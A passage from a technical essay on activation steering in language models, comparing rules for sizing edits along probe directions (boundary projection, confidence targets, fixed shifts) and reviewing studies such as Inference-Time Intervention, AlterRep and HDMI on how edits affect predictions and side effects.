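instead of 0.989. Nearly all of that is margin. The formula in λ depends on the scale as well. With ‖w‖ = 0.5, values of λ up to 1.6 would move no state at all, and λ = 3.2 would set a target of 0.375, on the wrong side of the boundary.

People usually choose the penalty for reasons unrelated to edit size. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for training probes and steering with them, selects the penalty on validation data. It then rescales the weight vector w to length one and sets the strength of the edit separately, so the original length of w doesn't affect how far the state moves. With a confidence target, that length does affect the distance, so a penalty chosen for classification also changes the size of the edit.

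The problem is most serious for probes with few examples and many dimensions. A flat boundary can almost always perfectly separate 200 hidden states with 4,096 entries each. Once it does, making w longer always reduces the training loss, so only the penalty or the stopping point of training limits its length. Without either limit, the margin would shrink towards zero, and moving a state to the target confidence would amount to projecting it onto the boundary.

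Calibrating the probe removes the arbitrary factor, but if the probe separates the groups well, a state at 0.95 confidence can still be unlike the states that have the concept. Suppose two equally common groups, one without the concept and one with it, have signed distances from the boundary that follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The true probability of the concept then reaches 0.95 only 0.09 past the boundary. That is more than three and a half standard deviations below the centre of the group with the concept, and almost no real example has a score that low.

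The best reply is to set the target from the scores of real examples that have the concept, preferably ones the probe did not see in training. If their median score is s*, the edit is

δ = ((s* − s)/‖w‖²) w

If the median is 4, A moves (4 + 2)/5 = 1.2. Dividing the weights and bias by ten also divides the median by ten, so A again moves (0.4 + 0.2)/0.5 = 1.2. The confidence at the median falls from 0.98 to 0.60, but the edited state is in the same place.

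The percentile rule that Koh and colleagues used for bird concepts has the same advantage, since percentiles scale with the scores. But they took the 95th percentile over all the training images, not just those with the concept. If only 3 per cent of the training images show a concept and the scores separate cleanly, the 95th percentile score belongs to an image without it. Corrections worked less well in the networks that used this rule than in one whose final part had trained on true values of 0 and 1, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the rule was part of the reason.

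Computing the percentile only over examples with the concept avoids that error, but the percentile must still be chosen. Activation capping uses the 25th, while MERA, discussed below, calibrates its threshold. The median puts the edited state in the middle of the scores for real examples of the concept. The tenth percentile gives a shorter edit, and the edited state still scores higher than one in ten of those examples.

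## Adding a shift of the same size to every state

A fixed shift adds the same vector to every hidden state:

h' = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction, and the strength α is a number chosen in advance, so the shift is the same wherever h starts. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) calls this uniform steering and uses it as a control condition, to see what a shift does when its size doesn't depend on the individual item.

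With v = w/‖w‖ and α = 1, the shift adds 5 to every score in the running example.

| State | Score before | Score after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.953 |
| B | −6 | −1 | 0.0025 | 0.269 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

A ends up almost exactly where a confidence target of 0.95 would put it. B stops 0.2 short of the boundary, so the probe still classifies it as lacking the concept. C already had the concept, but the shift moves it anyway. Skipping states like C would require the probe score, and therefore the bias b, which a fixed shift doesn't otherwise need.

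### What α stands for

Published values of α are hard to compare because v has no standard length. The next table shows the edit size at α = 1 under four conventions for its length. It uses a probe with ‖w‖ = 5 and the two groups from the previous section, whose signed distances from the boundary have means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Choice of v | Edit size at α = 1 | What the size depends on |
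|---|---|---|
| Raw probe weights, w | 5 | The penalty on large weights in training |
| Unit vector, w/‖w‖ | 1 | Nothing else |
| Difference between the two group means | 2 | The examples used to compute the means |
| Unit vector times the standard deviation of all the states along it | 1.03 | How widely the states spread in that direction |

Using the difference of means gives α a natural unit, because α = 1 moves the average state without the concept to the average state with it. With a unit vector, α = 1 may be a large edit in one layer and a negligible one in another.

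Steering strengths vary widely. In the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla and colleagues used values of α from 200 to 350 for raw probe weights and from 3 to 6 for differences of means. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, tried strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model and up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose hidden states were shorter at the layer used.

Some researchers therefore express the edit size as a fraction of the length of the hidden states. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers continuations of passages from Joseph Conrad's novel between calm and storm, tests shifts from 0.05 to 0.5 times the average length at each layer. Every state in a layer still gets the same shift. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses a fraction of each state's own length. This makes α comparable across layers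 and models, but the size of the shift now depends on the state's length rather than its distance from the boundary, so State A, at the origin, would not move.

A probe can also be used to set the size of the shift. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe confidence as the average true one. For a mean-difference probe, the result is the difference of means. For logistic regression it is a shorter vector, because moving along w is the shortest way to raise the score by a given amount. If the means in the running example differed by (0, 1), the mean difference would add 4 to the score with a length of 1, while (0.48, 0.64), which lies along w, would add the same 4 with a length of 0.8.

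They then tested whether these shifts made Llama 2 models label false statements about Spanish words as true, and true ones as false. They had trained the probes on statements about cities and their negations. The table shows what fraction of the gap between the model's answers to true and false statements each shift closed. A value of 1 means that the model treated the edited statements just like unedited ones of the other kind.

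| Model and shift | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 70B, logistic regression | 0.61 | 1.00 |

*MURANO* (2026), a software library for such experiments, reproduced the first row closely, with 0.88 and 0.98. Each shift turns an average false statement into an average true one according to its own probe. Yet on the smaller model, the logistic regression shift had less than half the effect of the difference of means shift one way and little more than half the other way. The comparison doesn't show whether its direction or its shorter length caused this. Li and colleagues, whose method appears below, tuned the strength separately for each direction, and the difference of means still did better.

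### How many states a given shift carries across

A shift of size α along w moves a state across the boundary exactly when the state starts less than α away from it. The share of states that cross is therefore the cumulative distribution of these distances, evaluated at α. Plotting this share against α requires only the probe and a sample of states without the concept.

For example, suppose the distances of these states follow a bell curve centred at 1. The table shows how many are on the "present" side after the shift.

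| Edit size | Share across, standard deviation 0.25 | Share across, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

(With the wider spread, 2.3 per cent of the states start on the "present" side.)

A shift equal to the average distance from the boundary moves only half the states across, whatever the spread. Moving nearly all of them across requires an α large enough for states far from the boundary, and every other state then moves just as far. With the wider spread, moving 97.7 per cent across takes a shift of 2 for every state, about twice the average edit under boundary projection.

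If v is at an angle θ to w, a shift of length α along v moves each state α cos θ towards the boundary, so only states that started less than α cos θ away cross it. For the mean difference (0, 1) in the example above, cos θ is 0.8, so states that started more than 0.8 away wouldn't cross after a shift of length 1.

### The case for one size

There are good reasons to use a fixed shift even though B fails to cross the boundary. One is that it requires little information. The other two rules depend on the bias b, and a confidence target also depends on the length of w. A fixed shift needs only a direction and a size α, which can be tuned on the outcome that matters, such as the share of truthful answers. If the model's prediction flips well past the probe's boundary, this tuning will find a larger α even if no one knows why it is needed.

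The strength α has to be tuned on separate data, since picking the best value on the test questions would inflate the result. *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions in half. It uses one half to pick the strength whose effect differs most from that of random vectors of the same strength, then keeps that strength fixed when testing on the other half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues still describe the choice of strength in practice as largely heuristic.

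Fixed shifts also preserve the differences between states along w. A and B stay 4 points apart in score, whereas a confidence target gives both the same score. The shift multiplies the probe's odds for every state by e⁵, or about 148. A reasoner's odds would change in the same way if the prior probability of the concept changed but the evidence in each input did not. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) argues that steering affects the model's own beliefs in this way, by adding a constant to their log-odds. In its experiments, the rate at which a model's answers matched a persona followed an S-shaped curve as the shift grew, which is what this account predicts.

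Whether such differences are worth preserving depends on the task. If the aim is a generally more cautious model, it makes sense for a plainly harmless request to stay further from refusal than a doubtful one. But B's stronger evidence for "singular" only makes it harder to turn every singular subject into a plural one.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to add the same shift to every state in a group. It considers affine edits, which multiply the state by a matrix and add a vector. Of the affine edits that bring the mean of one group onto the mean of the other, adding the difference of means to every state gives the smallest average squared length of the changes. This average is never less than the squared length of the average change, which must equal the gap between the means. The two quantities are equal only when every state changes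 by the same vector.

Boundary projection is the smallest edit that moves every state to the boundary. The fixed mean shift is also a smallest edit, but it only has to move the average state to a typical position on the other side.

The shift matches the average but leaves the spread unchanged. This is an advantage if both groups have the same spread in every direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that for bell-shaped groups with equal covariances, a pure shift is the optimal transport map, meaning it turns one whole distribution into the other with the least movement. When the covariances differ, the map also has to stretch or squeeze the states, and Singh and colleagues derive a version that does. If states without the concept have a standard deviation of 0.5 along w and those with it have 0.25, a pure shift produces a group twice as spread out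 along w as the real one.

### Inference-time intervention

An early method shows what tuning on the outcome can lead to. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted LLaMA-7B to repeat fewer popular misconceptions. They edited the outputs of attention heads, the components of a layer that gather information from other tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the output of every head to separate true answers from false ones. The best head reached an accuracy of 83.3 per cent.
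2. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, choose a direction θ and measure the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
4. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every token.

Scaling the shift by σ lets one α work for heads whose outputs differ in scale. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best values of K and α, so they searched for them on a small share of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by always declining to comment. The score rose and then fell as α increased, and they chose K = 48 and α = 15.

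In any distribution, at most one value in 225 lies 15 or more standard deviations from the mean, so a shift of that size moves practically every output far past a probe's boundary if the boundary is anywhere near the middle of the data. A shift of two or three standard deviations would have carried most of them across. The shift that worked best for the model's answers was evidently much larger than the one needed to cross the probes' boundaries. This may be partly because the method edits only a few heads, and a single head has little influence. Shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed the score.

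| Direction | Tuned α | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% |

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. These models are old and small, but the method still has a practical advantage. The added vector is the same for every input, so it can be written into the network's bias terms once, and the edit then adds no computation when the model runs. Boundary projection and confidence targets can't be built in this way because they have to compute a score for each state.

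The shift also acts on answers that were already right, and it can make them false. Li and colleagues list 24 questions that invite stereotypes, ten of which the model answered truthfully without the edit. The shift corrected nine false answers but turned two of the ten true ones false. For example, the unedited model answered that there is no country where everyone loves anime, but the edited model named Japan.

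### The same constant in different contexts

Bhalla and colleagues compare several editing methods, most of which translate the hidden state into a list of features that people can interpret, change one feature, and translate the list back. They warn that setting that feature to the same constant every time can have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts, because the other features may be weak in one context and strong in another. For these methods, they therefore set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest feature present.

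They made no such adjustment for linear probes and steering vectors, to which they simply applied h + αv. The worry plausibly carries over, since the same vector is a bigger disturbance to a short state than to a long one. The normalised distance that they use to compare edits makes this visible:

‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

A shift of length 10 has a normalised distance of 0.5 for a state of length 20, but only 0.2 for a state of length 50.

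They tested the methods on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 210 open-ended prompts such as the start of a sentence about a favourite museum. An edit counted as a success if the generated text mentioned the intended topic, for example coffee, chess or San Francisco. With every method, the success rate rose with the normalised distance and then levelled off. To reach reasonable success rates, probes and steering vectors needed considerably larger edits than the logit lens, which reads features from the hidden state with the model's output matrix.

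In sample outputs from Gemma 2 2B where the topic appeared and the text still made sense, the normalised distance was 0.6 for steering vectors and 0.7 or 0.8 for probes. In other words, the added vector was more than half as long as the state itself. (At 1.1 and above, the samples broke down into repetition, a cost examined below.)

All the probes classified their training and test sentences perfectly, but Bhalla and colleagues suspect that they had learned spurious correlations, features that accompany the topic in the training sentences but don't make the model write about it. Much of a long shift may then move the state without bringing the output closer to the topic. If so, a larger α compensates for a poor direction, and the tuned value reflects the quality of v as much as the distance to any boundary.

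### Whether the data can supply α

Tuning α requires generating and judging a lot of text, so it would be convenient to compute it from the hidden states alone. The distance between the two groups is the obvious candidate. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested the related idea that steering works better when the groups are more widely separated. They used 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, pirate talk, formatting habits and impersonations of scientists such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour they took the difference of means at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour.

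Separation accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in trait scores (a correlation of −0.045). As α grew from 1 to 20, the trait became stronger and then weaker, and different kinds of behaviour peaked at different values of α. Bas and Novak conclude that simple statistics of the vectors can't be used to choose α in advance.

That conclusion is probably right, but this correlation is only indirect evidence for it. The analysis compared separation with how strong the trait was, not with the value of α that worked best. It also used the level of the trait instead of the increase over unsteered answers, so a trait the model already shows, such as agreeableness, could score well even if steering did nothing. And the paper describes separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear what the correlation measures.

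Later work found that separation was strongly related to steerability when divided by the spread. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared distance between the means by the total variance within the groups. Across 38 datasets, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of six models. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) also found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose examples separated better along the line between the means.

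Suppose both groups have the same standard deviation, the boundary lies halfway between their means, and the shift equals the difference of means. The share of shifted states that end up on the "present" side then depends on how many standard deviations apart the means are, rather than on the raw distance between them. If the means are four standard deviations apart, 97.7 per cent of the shifted states end up on that side. If they are one standard deviation apart, 69 per cent do.

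However, the ratio predicts how well a behaviour responds to steering, not how strong the shift should be. Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer rises with α on multiple-choice questions. A longer mean-difference vector moves the state further for each unit of α, so part of the correlation may come from length alone. Length can't easily explain all of it, because a measure based only on angles predicted steerability nearly as well. That measure is the average agreement in direction between individual pairs of examples and the mean difference.

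The best α can change even for the same behaviour. When Bas and Novak computed the vector for a vegan persona from more examples, higher coefficients worked better, although the raw difference between the groups shrank. They attribute the improvement at higher coefficients to vectors from larger samples being more stable. If they left the vectors at their original length, some of the effect is expected, because a shorter v needs a larger α to produce an edit of the same size.

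## Does crossing the probe's boundary change the model's prediction?

Not necessarily, because the model has a boundary of its own. Suppose a language model is choosing between "is" and "are". Its output layer gives each word a number, called a logit, and the model prefers the word with the higher one. The difference between the two logits is the downstream margin, and the prediction flips where this margin crosses zero. At the last layer, leaving aside a final rescaling that many models apply, the margin has the same form as a probe score:

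m = u·h + c

The model's weights determine u and c, but w and b come from training the probe, so the two boundaries may differ. At earlier layers, the model's boundary is curved, and u describes it only near the current state. The value of c may also depend on the rest of the input. For example, if another token also carries information about the subject's number, an edit to one hidden state has to outweigh that evidence.

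### A probe boundary and a model boundary 16 degrees apart

In the running example, w = (3, 4) and b = −2. Let the downstream margin have u = (4, 3) and c = −4. The angle between u and w is about 16 degrees, so the probe's direction is close to the one the model uses. Each unit of movement along w raises the margin by u·w/‖w‖ = 4.8. State A starts with a margin of −4 and state B with −6.44, so the model's prediction flips at an edit size of 4/4.8 = 0.833 for A and 6.44/4.8 = 1.342 for B. Both states reach the probe's boundary before the prediction flips, at edit sizes of 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B.

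| Rule | Edit size for A | Margin of A afterwards | Edit size for B | Margin of B afterwards | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary projection | 0.4 | −2.08 | 1.2 | −0.68 | Neither |
| Fixed shift of length 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | −1.64 | Only A |
| Reflection | 0.8 | −0.16 | 2.4 | 5.08 | Only B |
| Confidence target of 0.95 | 0.989 | 0.75 | 1.789 | 2.15 | Both |

Reflection fails on A because A starts close to the probe boundary, so reflection moves it only a short way past. The confidence target succeeds because it moves every state 0.589 past the probe boundary, and the model's boundary lies 0.433 past the probe's for A and 0.142 for B. This success is partly luck, because with c = −5 instead of −4, A would need an edit of 1.042 and the same target would flip only B.

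The two boundaries are tilted relative to each other, so the gap between them depends on where a state lies along the probe boundary. The model's prediction flips at a probe confidence of 0.90 for A and 0.67 for B, so no single confidence marks the point where the model changes its answer. If the boundaries were parallel, the gap would be constant, and one well-chosen margin past the probe boundary would be enough to cross it for every state.

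If θ is the angle between u and w, a state with margin m flips at an edit size of

t = −m / (‖u‖ cos θ)

State A is at the origin, so its margin stays at −4 whichever way u points. The table shows how far A has to move along w as the angle grows.

| Angle between u and w | Edit size that flips A |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.8 |
| 16° | 0.83 |
| 60° | 1.6 |
| 80° | 4.6 |
| 89° | 46 |
| 90° | None |

At 80 degrees, only 0.8 of the 4.6 units of movement is along u, and almost all the rest has no effect on this prediction. At 90 degrees, no edit along w changes the margin. Past 90 degrees, an edit that makes the probe classify the concept as present moves the model's prediction the wrong way. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually within two degrees of a right angle, so a probe that has learned an irrelevant regularity could classify every example correctly and still be nearly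 useless for editing.

### Why an accurate probe can point in a poor direction

A probe can also tilt away from u without learning anything irrelevant. Suppose one entry of h is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, plus some noise, and a second entry contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so w points along (1, −1). But changing the subject from singular to plural changes only the first entry. If the model uses only that entry, moving h one unit along w raises it by only 0.71 and also lowers the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference of means doesn't have this problem, because the noise averages out and leaves a vector along (1, 0).

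To see how much this matters in language models, Sadeghi and Becker (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026) built a series of directions from a noise-cancelling probe to the difference of means. They tested the directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. Matching the strengths addresses the problem with Marks and Tegmark's comparison, where the two shifts differed in both direction and length.

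The best probes scored a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe's direction moved the margin between the true answer and the best false one only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did. The two directions steered sentiment about equally well. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference of means. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the test at ten layers.

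Sadeghi and Becker computed their probes from a formula instead of training them by logistic regression, so the percentages may not apply exactly to the probes described here. They advise checking how well a probe's direction steers the model before using it to steer, and that advice still applies.

### Erasing and reversing the subject's number in BERT

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* provides the closest controlled comparison of removing a concept with reversing it, using BERT. The model fills in the missing verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ... the door", where "locks" is correct because the subject, "boy", is singular. The researchers edited the hidden state at the gap to change the subject's grammatical number, and checked whether the number of the other noun, "keys", could still be read from the edited state.

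Judging an edit by the probe that guided it would be circular, so the researchers used 40 per cent of their sentences to train the probes that guided the edits, another 40 per cent to train separate validation probes, and the remaining 20 per cent for testing. They balanced the validation data so that one noun's grammatical number did not predict the other's. The validation probes identified the subject's number correctly in 99.4 per cent of cases and the other noun's in 88.4 per cent.

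Completeness measures how close the validation probe's probabilities for the target concept are to the intended ones after the edit. For a reversal with two possible values, it is simply the probability of the requested value. For an erasure, the ideal is one half for each value. If q is the probability of "plural", then

completeness of an erasure = 1 − 2|q − 0.5|

so a probability of 0.9 gives a completeness of only 0.2.

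Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the validation probe's probabilities for the other concept. It is 1 minus the change, divided by the largest change possible from that starting point. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. The study combines the two measures into their harmonic mean, called reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

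The harmonic mean is low if either measure is low, so an edit that changes nothing can't score well on selectivity alone.

The researchers tested AlterRep, which reverses the state's components along several probe directions, and INLP, the repeated projection method from *Null It Out*, which removes those components. Both used the same classifiers. They also tested gradient edits, which change the state to fool a nonlinear probe. The table gives each method's final-layer results at its most reliable setting, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) representing the gradient edits.

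| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (reversal), α = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| INLP (erasure), 8 directions removed | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| FGSM (reversal) | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |

Stopping at a neutral state did little to protect the other noun, since erasure was only 0.063 more selective than reversal. The resulting state also did not look neutral. A completeness of 0.331 means the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 0.83 on average.

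The method of measurement may explain part of that low score. As the researchers point out, English has no sentences whose subject lacks a number, so the validation probes were never trained on states like the ones erasure produces. But erasure also had a smaller and less consistent effect than AlterRep on BERT's own accuracy in choosing verb forms. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct form in 98.6 per cent of the test sentences. At most settings, AlterRep removed nearly all of that accuracy, and BERT almost always chose the form that matched the reversed number, a flip rate close to 100 per cent.

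These results favour going past the boundary, but they don't show how far to go. In the original version of AlterRep, α = 0.1 would put each reversed component on the other side of the boundary, at a tenth of its old distance from it. The edit would be only 10 per cent longer than a projection, which would make the perfect completeness remarkable. However, the formula in the study's appendix multiplies each term by the hidden state h where one would expect the probe's direction w. This is probably a misprint, but it leaves the scale of α, and therefore the size of the edits, uncertain.

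The comparison also differs from the choice between boundary projection and a confidence target because both methods compared edit several directions at once and use formulas without bias terms. AlterRep was the most reliable method only in BERT's last three layers, 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient edits were more reliable, which may mean that BERT represents number less linearly there. If so, moving further along a straight line wouldn't make AlterRep more reliable there.

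### Following the model's own margin

Khorasani and colleagues respond to the mismatch between the two boundaries by editing the hidden state without a probe. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), moves the state in the direction that most increases the margin, which is the difference between the logits of two competing words, such as "is" and "are". At the last layer, that direction is u. They prove that an edit of length ε can raise the margin by at most ε‖u‖, and that only an edit along u achieves this.

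In the running example, moving along u would flip A at 0.8 and B at 1.288, about 4 per cent sooner than moving along w. The difference is small because the angle between u and w is small.

HDMI does not stop at the model's boundary, though. The researchers used 30 steps of size 1, and at the last layer every step has the same direction, so the total edit is 30u, a fixed shift for each pair of words wherever the state starts. The experiment tests a better direction but provides little evidence about how small an edit would suffice.

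They repeated the agreement test with newer models, again using separate validation probes.

| Model and method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| Pythia-70M, HDMI | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-70M, AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |

HDMI is more reliable on both models, but only because it is more selective. AlterRep changes the subject's number slightly more completely. If the main problem with probes were that their edits failed to change the concept, we would expect AlterRep to change it less completely than HDMI. Khorasani and colleagues also can't tell from the validation probes whether AlterRep's edits changed the verb, and they did not score the models' output. Their argument that the two boundaries may differ is sound, but this experiment doesn't measure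 how often the difference prevents a flip.

Other parts of the study give more direct evidence about direction. When the researchers raised the wanted word's logit without lowering its rival's, completeness on Llama fell from 0.941 to 0.741, while selectivity barely changed. On some grammar tests with Pythia, the methods that relied on probes were unstable because the probes were only about 70 per cent accurate. In one agreement test on Pythia, AlterRep's completeness was 0.500, compared with 0.998 for HDMI.

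HDMI was not always the most reliable method. On one Llama test, using sentences in which a question word fills a gap later in the sentence, its reliability was 0.635, compared with 0.684 for AlterRep and 0.958 for FGSM. HDMI also requires specifying which words should become more likely and which less likely. This is easy for "is" and "are" but hard for toxicity, which can appear in many different words. For such concepts, a probe or a difference of means is often the only direction available.

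### Concepts that probes can read but edits cannot steer

If u and w are nearly perpendicular, a probe can be accurate at a layer where edits have no useful effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found this in Gemma-2-2B. A logistic regression probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer on each of five kinds of task, including arithmetic and completing sequences such as the days of the week. But adding the difference of means at early layers had no effect on the probability of the target word.

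For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised that probability by 0.004, while steering at the best layer raised it by 0.350. Probe accuracy was a better guide to which layer to steer for arithmetic, where the two increases were 0.113 and 0.130.

Billa proposes a different test: read the hidden state at an intermediate layer with the logit lens and check whether the correct word ranks first. This measures how well the state aligns with what the output layer reads. Across 23 or 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, the test's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

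Some of that correlation comes from the many concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts with accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 on two Qwen models and Llama-8B, but only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

The test also identified useful layers for changing facts in generated text. When a vector for changing "London" to "Paris" was applied at layer 22, Gemma continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of edit at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect.

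A larger edit might have worked in these failed cases. Billa used the difference of means as the vector, and its length was 112.5 for Europe and Asia, 13.9 for odd and even numbers, and 2.4 for natural and artificial things. Concepts with short vectors therefore received small edits, so it's hard to tell whether an edit failed because its direction was poor or because it was too small.

For odd and even numbers, there is independent evidence that the direction was wrong. When Billa passed the vector through the output matrix, more than 13,000 words ranked above "odd", the word the vector was supposed to promote. Lengthening the vector would raise the logits of those words even more.

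Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, varied both the strength and the direction of the steering. The study used medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other wrong answers with 71.6 per cent accuracy, a weak signal given that always guessing the more common kind would score 66.7 per cent. A second probe, which distinguished the same errors from correct answers, reached 81.5 per cent.

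Liu tried 29 settings of fixed linear steering, with strengths from 0.5 to 3.0, on up to 1,273 test questions. At a strength of 1.5, the added vector was about 17 per cent as long as the hidden state. No setting reliably improved the model's accuracy. Steering based on the stronger signal raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the range of chance, but lowered it by 3.8 points at a larger strength.

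The edits changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but not in the intended direction. For individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. As a check on the method, Liu also steered the model's tendency to refuse requests, and that worked.

One explanation is that the vector for these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to answer the question. About 88 per cent of the vector was shared with the vectors for other kinds of error, and removing the vector from the hidden state lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Timing may also matter. The probe read the state at the end of the answer. At the end of the question, before the model had begun to reason, a probe was 54.4 per cent accurate, close to chance, so there may have been little error to correct at that point.

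Another, simpler reason may be that the correct option changes from question to question. When it is A for one question and C for another, the direction u that raises the right answer above the wrong one also differs, so a fixed vector cannot match u on every question. A small nonlinear network trained to edit each state differently gained 2.8 points, which is some evidence that a different kind of edit can do better.

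### When to lengthen the edit and when to change direction

A small trial edit can help tell the two problems apart. Moving A by 0.1 along w raises its downstream margin from −4 to −3.52. At that rate, closing the remaining 3.52 would take another 0.733, which gives the correct total of 0.833. In a real network the rate changes as the edit grows, so the estimate needs checking at several edit sizes, but its sign and consistency are already informative.

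If the margin rises at a similar rate for most inputs, moving the hidden state farther should help. Michaelov and colleagues used LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso's method, to change the language of a story. For most models, targets far past the probe boundary worked best, which suggests that their margins rise this way. A confidence target can move the state far enough, provided its value is based on the model's flip rate on separate data and not on the probe alone.

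If the margin rises no faster than it does for random vectors of the same length, or rises for some inputs and falls for others, the direction or the layer is wrong. A larger move then mostly adds side effects. It is better to try the difference of means, a later layer or, where the competing words are known, the model's own margin.

Many cases fall in between. Li and colleagues' shift of 15 standard deviations along the probe's direction improved the model's answers, but less than shifting along the difference of means did. A very large edit can therefore help even when its direction is poor, so it is worth comparing other directions at the same level of side effects before accepting it.

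## How damage to other outputs grows with the size of the edit

A longer edit is more likely to flip the prediction, but it also does more damage to other outputs. How fast the damage grows depends on the measure. The score of another linear probe at the same layer changes in proportion to the edit size, by 0.6 per unit for the second probe in the running example. The model's average error on ordinary text barely changes for small edits, then rises at an increasing rate as the edit grows. The quality of generated text can stay steady up to some edit size and then drop sharply.

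### Measuring side effects

The standard measure of general damage is cross-entropy. Researchers run the edited model on ordinary text and average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each actual next token. Sadeghi and Becker instead measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions on neutral sentences before and after the edit. This is the average of log(p/p′) over the next tokens, where p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after the edit. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. Sadeghi and Becker warn that two edits with the same divergence on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

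Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so on text written by people both measure the same damage. Perplexity is much less reliable when a second model scores text that the edited model generated, because repetition also lowers it. Bhalla and colleagues found that it didn't match judgements of coherence, and *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that strongly steered Gemma 3 models produced strings of repeated emotion words with low perplexity.

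Benchmarks can also miss the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two models towards various personas and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For all but one persona, accuracy fell by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at steering strengths that made the models' text incoherent. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer takes only one token, whereas errors in longer text compound.

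Many researchers therefore ask another language model to judge coherence directly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) accept a steering strength only if the text keeps at least 90 per cent of the coherence score of the unsteered, well-behaved model. However, fixed shifts that they had chosen by testing single answers led to heavy repetition in conversations of several turns. The separate probes used for the selectivity scores above can detect changes in specific concepts, but only those for which someone has trained a probe.

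### A simplified model of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived mathematically how a fixed shift αv changes a model's predictions, where v is the difference of means. Real transformers are too complicated for this, so they analysed a simplified model with five assumptions:

- The vocabulary divides into groups of equal size, one for each concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters.
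- The text so far, called the context, contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from any.
- A token's probability depends only on whether it belongs to the same concept as the context, and is higher if it does.
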